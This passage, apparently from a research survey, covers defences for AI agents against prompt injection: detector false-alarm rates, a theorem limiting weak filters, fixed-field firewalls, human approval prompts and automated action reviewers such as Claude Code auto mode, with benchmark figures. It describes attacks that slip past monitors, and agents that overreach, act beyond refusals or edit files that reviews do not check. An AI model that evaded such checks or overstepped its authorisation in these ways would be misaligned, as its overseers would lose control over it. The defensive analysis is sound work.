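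The filters still helped, since adaptive attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence. But the two detectors also cut benign utility by a quarter to a half on every model. A low attack success rate can also be partly due to the model behind the filter. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the fixed attack only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any filter tested on it would have appeared to work very well.

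Ma and colleagues also sorted the user tasks by how much they left to outside text. Some requests state the action and all its details, some state the action but leave details such as the amount to a document, and some leave the action itself to the document. Adaptive attacks got past PIGuard in 17.3% of cases when the request was complete and in 54.2% when it left the action open. The finance manager's assistant would therefore be most exposed when she tells it to deal with the supplier mail, and much less exposed when she names the invoice and the amount. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, which restrict the agent's actions instead of scanning text, kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every kind of request, though DRIFT reduced benign utility by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o mini.

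Filters that look for instructions can miss attacks that don't read like instructions. The email in EchoLeak passed Microsoft's classifier as ordinary business mail, and Meta's Prompt Guard detector does little better than chance on emails that merely claim the user has agreed. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that separating instructions from data misses attacks that work by misrepresenting the context.

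### False alarms on harmless text

Filters can also fail by blocking safe text. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran the correct tool calls for AgentDojo's tasks with no attack and no language model involved, so the outputs were certain to be harmless. Liu then passed them through fifteen detectors. Some raised no false alarms, while one of the oldest flagged 78.5% of the AgentDojo outputs and 93.1% of those from τ-bench.

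In one AgentDojo task, the bank's tool returned a short message confirming a password change, and PIGuard gave it the maximum attack score. Because a task usually involves several tool outputs, the share of tasks blocked by false alarms is higher than the share of harmless outputs flagged. ProtectAI's second detector flagged 30.1% of harmless outputs, which would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks.

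Liu also compared how many attacks each detector caught when its threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless outputs. PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks on BIPIA, an older benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% on AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. These contained none of the attacks used in the test, but their emails and tables had the same form as those in the test. The best detector on AgentDojo, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% there and 100% on τ-bench. Its developers had trained it on instructions planted in documents and tool outputs, and Liu found no overlap with either benchmark in the training sources he could check.

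A developer should therefore test detectors on the outputs of the agent's own tools, as Liu recommends. Detectors would probably catch a determined attacker less often than Liu's results suggest, because Liu used only fixed attacks, but the false alarms do not depend on the attacker.

Training can reduce false alarms, but the improvement may not carry over to new text. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained a detector that scored above 0.98 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy but wrongly flagged 31% of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. Adding 419 harmless security-related examples to the training data cut false alarms on similar examples written for the test from 48% to 0.1%, but the rate on the public prompts stayed at 31%. Security staff are the people most likely to write such prompts, and they may have good reasons to discuss an attack with an assistant.

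### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the finance manager's assistant reads 10,000 messages, of which ten contain attacks. Its filter catches 82.2% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless messages, which matches the best AgentDojo result in Liu's comparison. On average the filter catches 8.2 of the ten attacks and flags 99.9 of the 9,990 harmless messages. The share of alarms that are false is

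99.9 / (99.9 + 8.2) = 92.4%

In general, if π is the share of messages that contain an attack, d the share of attacks that the filter catches and f its false positive rate, then

false share of alarms = f(1 − π) / [f(1 − π) + dπ]

The result depends heavily on π. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, provide one measurement of it. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed instructions aimed at AI systems on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. With d held at 82.2%, the formula gives these shares of false alarms:

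| Messages with an attack | False positive rate of 1% | False positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 54.6% | 10.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 92.4% | 54.9% |
| 1 in 124,000 | 99.9% | 99.3% |

The web figure is probably too low for a company's mailbox. Khodayari and colleagues searched for known phrases, so they missed attacks worded differently, and a criminal who targets a firm will send it far more attacks than a random web page contains. But even if one message in a thousand were an attack, more than nine in ten alarms would be false. *PromptShield* (2025) concludes that developers of detectors should prioritize a low false positive rate over catching every attack.

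Long tasks make a false alarm more likely. If false alarms are independent and occur on 1% of outputs, an agent that reads a hundred outputs has a 1 − 0.99^100 = 63% chance of at least one false alarm. The Horizon-Labs detector raised none on AgentDojo's 339 harmless outputs, but a detector that raises false alarms on 0.9% of harmless outputs would also raise none on that many outputs about 5% of the time. On τ-bench, the Horizon-Labs detector's false-alarm rate was 0.7%.

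A filter can be useful even if a high share of its alarms are false. If the assistant only sets the flagged messages aside for the manager to read later, a hundred unnecessary alarms may be worth tolerating to stop eight thefts. False alarms are much more disruptive if each one stops a task. Filters like the Sanitizer have an advantage here, because they can delete one sentence and pass on the rest.

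### A theorem about filters weaker than the model

The detectors in Liu's comparison have between 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters, usually far fewer than the models they protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit on what such filters can do. They consider a model that nobody trusts and a filter that accepts or rejects each prompt before the model receives it. The filter's developers may query the model during training but have no access to its inner workings. The theorem makes three assumptions:

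- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- Harmless prompts are highly varied, and the filter must accept nearly all of them.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that take a long computation to solve, even on many computers at once.

The best-known candidate for such a puzzle uses a number n that is the product of two secret primes, p and q. The task is to find

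r^(2^t) mod n

for a given r and a large t. As far as anyone knows, without p and q this takes t squarings, one after another. The creator of the puzzle knows the primes, so she can first reduce the exponent to e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1) and then compute r^e mod n, which is quick.

According to the theorem, for any source G of varied harmless prompts, there exist another source G′, about as fast as G, and a model M′ that can produce harmful output when given prompts from G′. No filter that runs significantly faster than M′ can distinguish these prompts from those of G. The proof relies on a puzzle that M′ has enough time to solve but the filter does not.

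Ball and colleagues also prove that, for some models and some definitions of harm, no efficient filter can pick out the harmful outputs, even one that runs for longer than the model. They prove that filters that rewrite prompts rather than reject them also fail for some models, provided that a certain kind of watermark can survive the rewriting.

The theorem shows that a model like M′ exists, but it does not show that the models people use behave like it. M′ solves a puzzle hidden in its input and obeys the result, and Ball and colleagues accept that this may be contrived. They respond that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often preceded real thefts, including one of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. This history is a good reason not to rely on a filter alone, but it does not show how often filters fail against real attacks.

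The main assumption also doesn't hold for every filter. In Bhagwatkar's tests, the Sanitizer ran on GPT-4o, the same model as the agent, so it was not much weaker. Ball and colleagues have separate theorems for stronger filters, but these require the model to cooperate with the attacker through a cryptographic key. The main theorem rules out a fast filter that is guaranteed to work for every model. This is compatible with Liu's advice to use detectors together with controls that limit what the agent can do. A filter is most useful against attacks that people reuse without changes, as some participants did in Gray Swan's contest.

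### Replacing free text with fixed fields

A filter that has to recognise attacks is at a disadvantage, because its developers must anticipate every possible wording and an attacker needs only one that they missed. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, designed a filter that does not have to recognise attacks. They study assistants that negotiate with outside agents, such as a travel company's. Their Language Converter processes each incoming message in three steps:

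1. A language model reads the message and fills in a fixed set of fields, such as a hotel's star rating and its price per night.
2. An ordinary program deletes any field that is not on the list and any value of the wrong kind. A price has to be a number, for example, and a room type has to be one of a few permitted words.
3. The program replaces names that nobody can list in advance, such as those of hotels, with neutral labels. It restores the names when the assistant replies.

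An attacker may mislead the language model in the first step, but the program still checks the result. There is no field for pressure to book quickly or for an instruction to open the user's calendar, so neither reaches the assistant.

A second filter makes the user's private data less specific before the assistant receives it, for example by replacing a home address with "the Paris area". This filter never receives the outside agent's messages, so they can't influence it. The Minimizer is less protected because it works on arguments that the agent wrote after reading untrusted text.

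Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the two filters together against 864 attacks in travel planning, real estate and insurance. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the filters cut the success rate of attempts to extract private data from 84.7% to 10.2%, and of attempts to manipulate the assistant's decisions or actions from 60.4% to 3.4%. In travel planning, the Language Converter alone cut the success rate of manipulation from 55.3% to 1.1%. The quality of the finished plans mostly stayed the same or improved. The filters' rules came from conversations with two of the four simulated users in each domain, so the test was not fully independent, but Abdelnabi and colleagues report that the rules also protected the other users.

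The method needs a task with a predictable vocabulary. Abdelnabi and colleagues accept that it cannot work for a general search assistant, which has to read whatever is on a page. It would suit invoices, because most contain the same few items, such as an amount, a due date and an account number. The supplier's request for order records would not fit any field, so the assistant would never receive it. But a criminal's account number in the correct format would pass, because the program checks only the format. The firm would still need a list of approved payees, or a person to check each payment before it goes out.

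## Human approval of agent actions: an experiment with 1,053 testers

If the finance manager's firm wants someone to check each payment before it goes out, the harness can show her a consent prompt, also called an approval prompt. The prompt protects her only if she reads it, can tell from it what will happen, and refuses bad actions. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received a prompt for a clearly dangerous command, and 910 approved it.

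### Earlier research on permissions and warnings

Android phones once relied on the same assumptions. When a user installed an app, the phone listed the permissions the app requested, and the user could cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 more in a laboratory. Only 17% of the laboratory group looked at the permissions during installation, and 42% did not know the permissions existed, according to slides by a co-author, Egelman (2012). Even reading the list would not have been enough for most people, since only 3% of the survey respondents could answer all three questions about what permissions meant.

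Browser warnings did better in *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), which collected data on more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. For invalid security certificates, they continued past a third of Firefox's warnings but 70.2% of Chrome's. In a passage that Bitdefender quotes, Akhawe and Felt take the high Chrome figure as a sign that a warning's design can have a very large effect.

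These were real warnings on people's own computers, so they are good evidence that warnings can work. But a browser warns about malware only when there is a specific reason for suspicion. A coding agent's prompts are more like the Android list, because the agent may ask for approval dozens or hundreds of times a day, mostly for routine commands.

### The experiment

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment. A research vendor recruited professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was under test. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

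Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, whereas Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. With so many testers, chance would typically move the human figure by at most about two percentage points.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits habituation, in which people respond less to a signal the more often they meet it. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, so the drop may also have another cause. If hasty testers got through more prompts, they would make up a larger share of those who saw the dangerous prompt late.

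Habituation cannot explain most of the failures, however. Even early in a session, testers approved about five dangerous commands in six.

### Testers with nothing to lose

Testers lost nothing by approving a destructive command, and some may have read the command and sensibly decided that it didn't matter in a test environment. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The experiment cannot separate these effects, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of how many dangerous commands developers would catch on their own employers' servers. This objection applies less to the fall during a session, because the stakes were equally low throughout.

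Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. In ordinary use of Claude Code, people refuse 3% of permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, their 5% refusal rate late in a session would be barely higher.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it was about to make its automated check the default. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, nevertheless accepted that constant requests for approval do not lead to safe behaviour. But he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about prompt injection.

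*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers users who did have something to lose. It analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. The reports can't show how often approval fails, because people rarely report damage that a prompt prevented.

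### Approval in everyday use

People who use Claude Code on their own projects approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97 requests in 100 were harmless, so the rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic accepts that most requests probably are routine. It contrasts them with the plans Claude presents before starting a task, which users reject 39% of the time. Users evidently read these plans, but they may reject one only because they prefer a different approach, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

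Many users have also chosen to receive fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves certain shell commands automatically. Anthropic says 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

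Surveys suggest that developers who are careful in other parts of their job are not necessarily careful with approval prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, 64% of whom often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who did not (43%). This link remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

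In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 practitioners about permission requests. 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, but 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

Habituation may also affect slower, more deliberate reviews. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia et al., 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. But the agents' code may have improved, which would justify more approvals, and the study had no direct measure of its quality.

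People can also miss defects when they pay close attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing agents ran tests and inspected the results but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

### Unrequested actions that seem helpful

A user may also understand a prompt and still approve an action she never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's requests. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount.

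Participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, much better than Anthropic's 13.6%. The plain wording probably helped, but Yan's session was also short, and more than a third of its prompts concerned unrequested actions. Approval varied widely across the seven unrequested actions. In this group, 88.2% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, while 35.3% approved the permanent deletion of an old timesheet.

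The finance manager could make a similar choice. She asked only for a summary, but the prompt names a supplier she knows and a £1,200 invoice that the firm owes, so she may approve the payment. Yan would count this as a failure to block an unrequested action. However, if the manager read the prompt and wanted to pay, she arguably authorised the payment.

### Effects beyond the approved action

Some approvals cover less than the user thinks. When a developer approves installing a software package, for example, the installer may run further scripts, which may write files or contact other computers. The stored record of the approval can contain the exact command but omit these effects. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) call this gap "agent approval laundering", which is also the title of their paper. It can arise without deception, because ordinary developer tools work this way even when a person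 types the command. But someone who controls the files that a command relies on can add an effect without changing the command.

Let Rep(p) be the types of effect that an approval record p lists, and Eff(τ) the types that occur in a run τ. The record covers the command if, for every run that could follow from it,

Eff(τ) ⊆ Rep(p)

A record may list effects that never occur, but must not omit any that do. Zhang and colleagues use six types: starting a process, changing a file, changing environment settings, using the network, using a container, and using a tool through the Model Context Protocol. They compared 111 approval records with what happened when the commands ran, and counted the records that omitted at least one type of effect:

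| Information about the effects | Incomplete, of 111 records | Incomplete, of the 11 from public software projects |
|---|---|---|
| The record's own fields | 40 | 10 |
| Also general knowledge of what the command does | 17 | 2 |
| Also project files available before approval | 13 | 0 |

In the public projects, everything missing from the records was therefore available before anyone had to decide. The other 100 records came from test cases, so the totals do not show how common the gap is in practice. Zhang and colleagues also found that none of the 40 gaps had enough evidence to link a permitted approval fully to the run that followed. They did not measure how often the omissions misled anyone.

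They also prove a limit on any decision rule that depends only on the information in the record. Suppose two runs present exactly the same information, but a policy requires approval of one and refusal of the other. The rule must approve both with the same probability, so it cannot always approve the first and always refuse the second. Reading the prompt more carefully would not help, because it lacks the information needed to tell the two runs apart.

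### Fewer prompts, or approval of plans

Yan's experiment partly tested whether asking people less often counters habituation. In a second group, a model automatically allowed eight of the requested actions and left the other ten for participants to decide, including all seven unrequested ones. These participants blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no better than those who answered all 18 prompts.

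A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they were prompted about. Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue, so a developer who receives hundreds might benefit more from receiving fewer. But the early results in Anthropic's experiment suggest that many dangerous commands would still get through.

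A sandbox isolates the agent's tools so that they can do little harm, which can reduce the number of approval prompts without relying on the user's judgement. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approach safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Willison also favours keeping dangerous tools and data out of an agent's reach.

Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one that people seem to think about. However, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a general plan cannot catch an error in the details. The finance manager could approve a plan to pay the day's invoices without seeing that one account number was wrong. If the assistant reads her emails only after she approves the plan, she also has no chance to consider what they might lead it to do.

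### Clearer prompts, and prompts for irreversible actions

Approval prompts could describe an action's consequences as well as its command. Salerno and colleagues suggest showing whether the user can undo the action, and how. They also want users to be able to reject a whole approach. One developer they interviewed had refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but carried on with the task. The developer could not tell whether it was still complying with the refusals.

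Zhang and colleagues tested fuller records, which list effects that a program predicts from the project's files before approval. Across 17 workflows, the number of effects missing from the records fell from ten to three. But the policy that used these predictions requested an extra approval in 17 of 18 cases, nine of which had no additional type of effect. They afterwards tried a stricter rule on the same data. It reduced the requests to seven but did not request approval in two of the seven cases with missing effects. More informative prompts can therefore lead to too many prompts again.

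Another option is to prompt users mainly before irreversible actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says people cannot approve every action in long tasks, and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Users seem willing to concentrate on such actions, since 76.6% of Salerno's respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel. If an action is irreversible, the prompt has to come first, because asking afterwards only notifies the user.

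Software must also recognise which actions need human approval. Yan's classifier sorts tools by their consequences, using their names and descriptions. In a simulation of rules forbidding whole categories of action, it failed to stop 14% of the tools in a forbidden category. Some leaks involve no action that anyone would think to require approval for, as in EchoLeak, where the data left when the application displayed a picture.

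Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is practical where such changes are rare, but the finance manager's assistant sends emails and payments all day, and she cannot easily undo either. She could limit approval prompts to new payees and payments above £5,000, but then the £1,200 payment to the regular supplier would go out without a prompt.

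## Claude Code's auto mode: a model that checks actions against the user's request

A check that compared each payment with the finance manager's own words could stop the £1,200 payment without asking her anything, because she wanted only a summary. Anthropic has built this kind of intent check into its coding agent, Claude Code. In auto mode, as Anthropic calls it, a second language model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a trial on 24 March. In August, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on most plans, and in October announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

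Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: the agent may be overeager and go beyond what the user authorised, misjudge what an action will affect, be hijacked by a stranger's text, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned the check mainly for overeagerness and honest mistakes, because its own staff had encountered both. In one case, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a shared repository.

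### The order of decisions

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes how Claude Code decides on each action. It goes through these steps and stops at the first one that applies:

1. It applies any rule that the user or an administrator has written to allow a command, refuse it or ask about it. Auto mode suspends the broadest "allow" rules, such as one that permits every Python program, because they would let almost anything skip the review.
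2. It allows the agent to read files and to edit files in the project's folder. There are a few exceptions, such as edits to certain protected files.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the second model, the classifier. This includes most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

Anthropic exempts edits in the project folder because they make up much of a coding agent's routine work, and developers can inspect and undo them later with version control.

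The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it outputs a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it would block the action, the second stage runs on the same input, and the model reasons before it decides. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs.

The classifier also has written rules, and Anthropic sets out their order of precedence. Hard blocks apply even when the user asks for the action. Soft blocks cover destructive actions such as a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history. A soft block can be lifted by an exception written in advance or by a user message that describes the exact action, such as "force-push this branch". "Clean up the repo" is not specific enough. If payments were under a soft block, neither a request for a summary nor "deal with the supplier mail" would authorise the £1,200.

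### What the classifier receives

Claude Code gives the classifier the user's messages, the project's file of standing instructions, and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. It removes the agent's prose so the agent cannot influence the classifier's decision by claiming, for example, that the user has already agreed. It also removes the results of tool calls, because hostile text usually enters through them. Google's reviewing model in Chrome is isolated from web pages for the same reason.

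Because of this isolation, if the agent cancels a computing job by its number, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent took the number from a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic accepted this drawback after testing other arrangements. When the classifier was also given the agent's prose and the tool results, it caught fewer overeager actions. It caught the most when given only the tool calls, but it also blocked actions that the user had plainly requested.

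The main agent still reads the tool results, so a separate program scans them first. Unlike the Sanitizer, which deletes suspicious text, this program adds a warning and leaves the text in place. To succeed, an attack has to mislead the agent, despite any warning, into taking an action that the classifier labels both safe and requested.

Claude can also delegate work to other agents. The classifier reviews the task when Claude hands it over, each action that needs review along the way, and the finished work. The first review matters because the new agent receives Claude's instructions where a user's message would normally be, so anything in them would look authorised. *Ajar* (2026), a test of several defences, reports that auto mode allowed every tool call tested when the instruction for the call was in the user's message.

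When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March, if the session was unattended and there was nobody to ask, Claude Code ended it at the limit. According to the current documentation, it refuses the action and lets Claude carry on, which gives a hijacked agent more attempts.

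### Anthropic's first measurements

Anthropic published its first error rates in March. They come from three different sets of actions, and the classifier then ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Actions tested | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
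| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets through a larger share of dangerous actions. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, an agent that makes a hundred harmless calls has a 33% chance (1 − 0.996^100) of at least one wrongful block, if errors are independent. This is tolerable because Claude can try again after a block and the session continues.

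The false negative rate of 17% is much less certain because it is based on about nine misses in 52 actions. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also excludes actions that nobody noticed, since it came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Anthropic had also used the same 52 actions to tune the first stage.

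In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, one user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits. It regards the 17% miss rate as a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

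### Planted commands, flagged sessions and Apollo's attacks

Anthropic published further tests in August, when it made auto mode the default. In the experiment with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the planted commands (89%), while the testers refused 13.6%. Auto mode's performance did not decline as sessions grew longer. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. But every planted command was clearly dangerous, whereas most of the misses in March concerned whether the user had agreed to something.

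Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A language model graded each session for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm meant harm at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of flagged sessions under manual approval.

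This comparison has the advantage of using real work, but users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier jobs. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the percentage for auto mode would fall even if the mode prevented nothing.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks and withheld a separate set. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Across both sets, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

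The 7% includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. On the set that Apollo kept back, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had caught. If misses on that set also began at 12%, they would have fallen to

0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88% ≈ 7.8%

so most of the improvement seems to carry over to attacks that Anthropic had not seen. Anthropic cautions that 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points.

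### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex has a comparable feature called Auto-review, released in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, and when it asks to do something outside it, a separate agent decides in the user's place, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases.

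On OpenAI's artificial test cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions. It refused 99.3% of prompt-injected actions that involved running outside code, uploading data or stealing secrets. That figure falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though Trębacz and colleagues say most of those misses were not serious. They also report that OpenAI's testers had misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they do not expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees.

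Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to compare the two products in July. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, with attacks that it had optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic reports these attack success rates:

| Model and product | No review | With automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
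| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

If the average of 0.09% covers the same three Claude models, it represents about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing left to block, and the test is mostly evidence about the models' own resistance. The test is more informative about Auto-review, which prevented about 69% of the attacks that succeeded without it. This reduction was smaller than in OpenAI's own tests, although the attacks differed. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison. Trajectory Labs used its own browser tools, so the test did not include either company's built-in browser protections.

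### The highest rate compatible with zero successes

Zero successes in 720 attempts does not mean that the true success rate is zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which n independent attempts would all fail only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 720, the bound is 0.42%. However, Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, and a model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again. If all ten runs of a scenario always had the same outcome, there would be only 72 independent results and the bound would be 4.1%. An attacker who emails ten thousand agents could succeed up to about 40 times under the first bound and about 400 times under the second.

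Neither bound covers new kinds of attack. The calculation treats the 72 scenarios as a random sample of the attacks that agents will meet, but attackers can look for attacks that the sample leaves out. Less than three weeks after Anthropic published the result, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reported attack success rates of up to 80%, in small samples, against Opus 5 in auto mode.

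Anthropic says in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations. In May, Anthropic wrote of the mode that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate", and said its engineers had put the most effort into limiting what an agent can reach.

### AmPermBench: 128 ambiguous requests

The highest published miss rates for auto mode come from a test with no attacker. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, AmPermBench, and ran it in April. Its tasks are to cancel old computing jobs, restart faulty services, delete old stored files and delete old code branches. Its 128 prompts combine these four kinds of task with four levels of directness, four of breadth and two of risk. A direct prompt might name the job to cancel, while a vague one says that the old jobs for a range of tickets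 "could use attention". An answer key lists the items that the agent may change in each case.

The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. A language model compared each with the answer key, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. Auto mode's decisions were as follows:

| Actions | Forbidden, allowed | Forbidden, blocked | Permitted, allowed | Permitted, blocked | False negative rate |
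|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 64 | 27 | 47 | 22 | 70.3% |
| File edits exempt from review | 51 | 0 | 42 | 0 | 100% |
| All | 115 | 27 | 89 | 22 | 81.0% |

The classifier also blocked 31.9% of the permitted actions it reviewed. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode on and 29.7% with no checks.

Ji and colleagues warn that these figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%. Part of the gap arises because the classifier does not check edits in the project folder. When the agent could not find the command it expected, it often edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects instead. It did this because the editing tool was available, not to evade review.

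Coverage explains only about 11 percentage points, the difference between 81.0% and 70.3%. How much those points matter depends on the project. In the benchmark, editing a local file canceled a job on a cluster. That would not usually happen on a real cluster, but some companies control their servers through files in a project folder.

Ambiguity accounts for much more. AmPermBench puts permitted and forbidden items with similar names side by side, and often leaves the agent to work out which are which. Anthropic warned at launch that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous or if Claude lacked context about its environment. Still, the benchmark is a fair test of what Anthropic intended, because Anthropic's own examples of actions that auto mode should block include an agent that is told "cancel my job" and picks the job with the closest name.

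The classifier became more cautious as risk increased, but not much more accurate. Between low-risk and high-risk settings, its false negative rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while its false positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

### Newer versions and clearer requests

Anthropic has changed auto mode considerably since April. The classifier now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, and in many sessions Anthropic's servers review actions as part of processing the agent's regular requests. New rules restrict where the agent may send sensitive data, and one blocks changes to a shared computing cluster that go beyond what the user named. Ordinary edits in the project folder are still exempt from review.

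*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 128 tasks in November with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of the 24 forbidden actions that reached it (54%). The automated reviewers approved 78 of 84 (93%) in Codex and 28 of 35 (80%) in Qwen Code.

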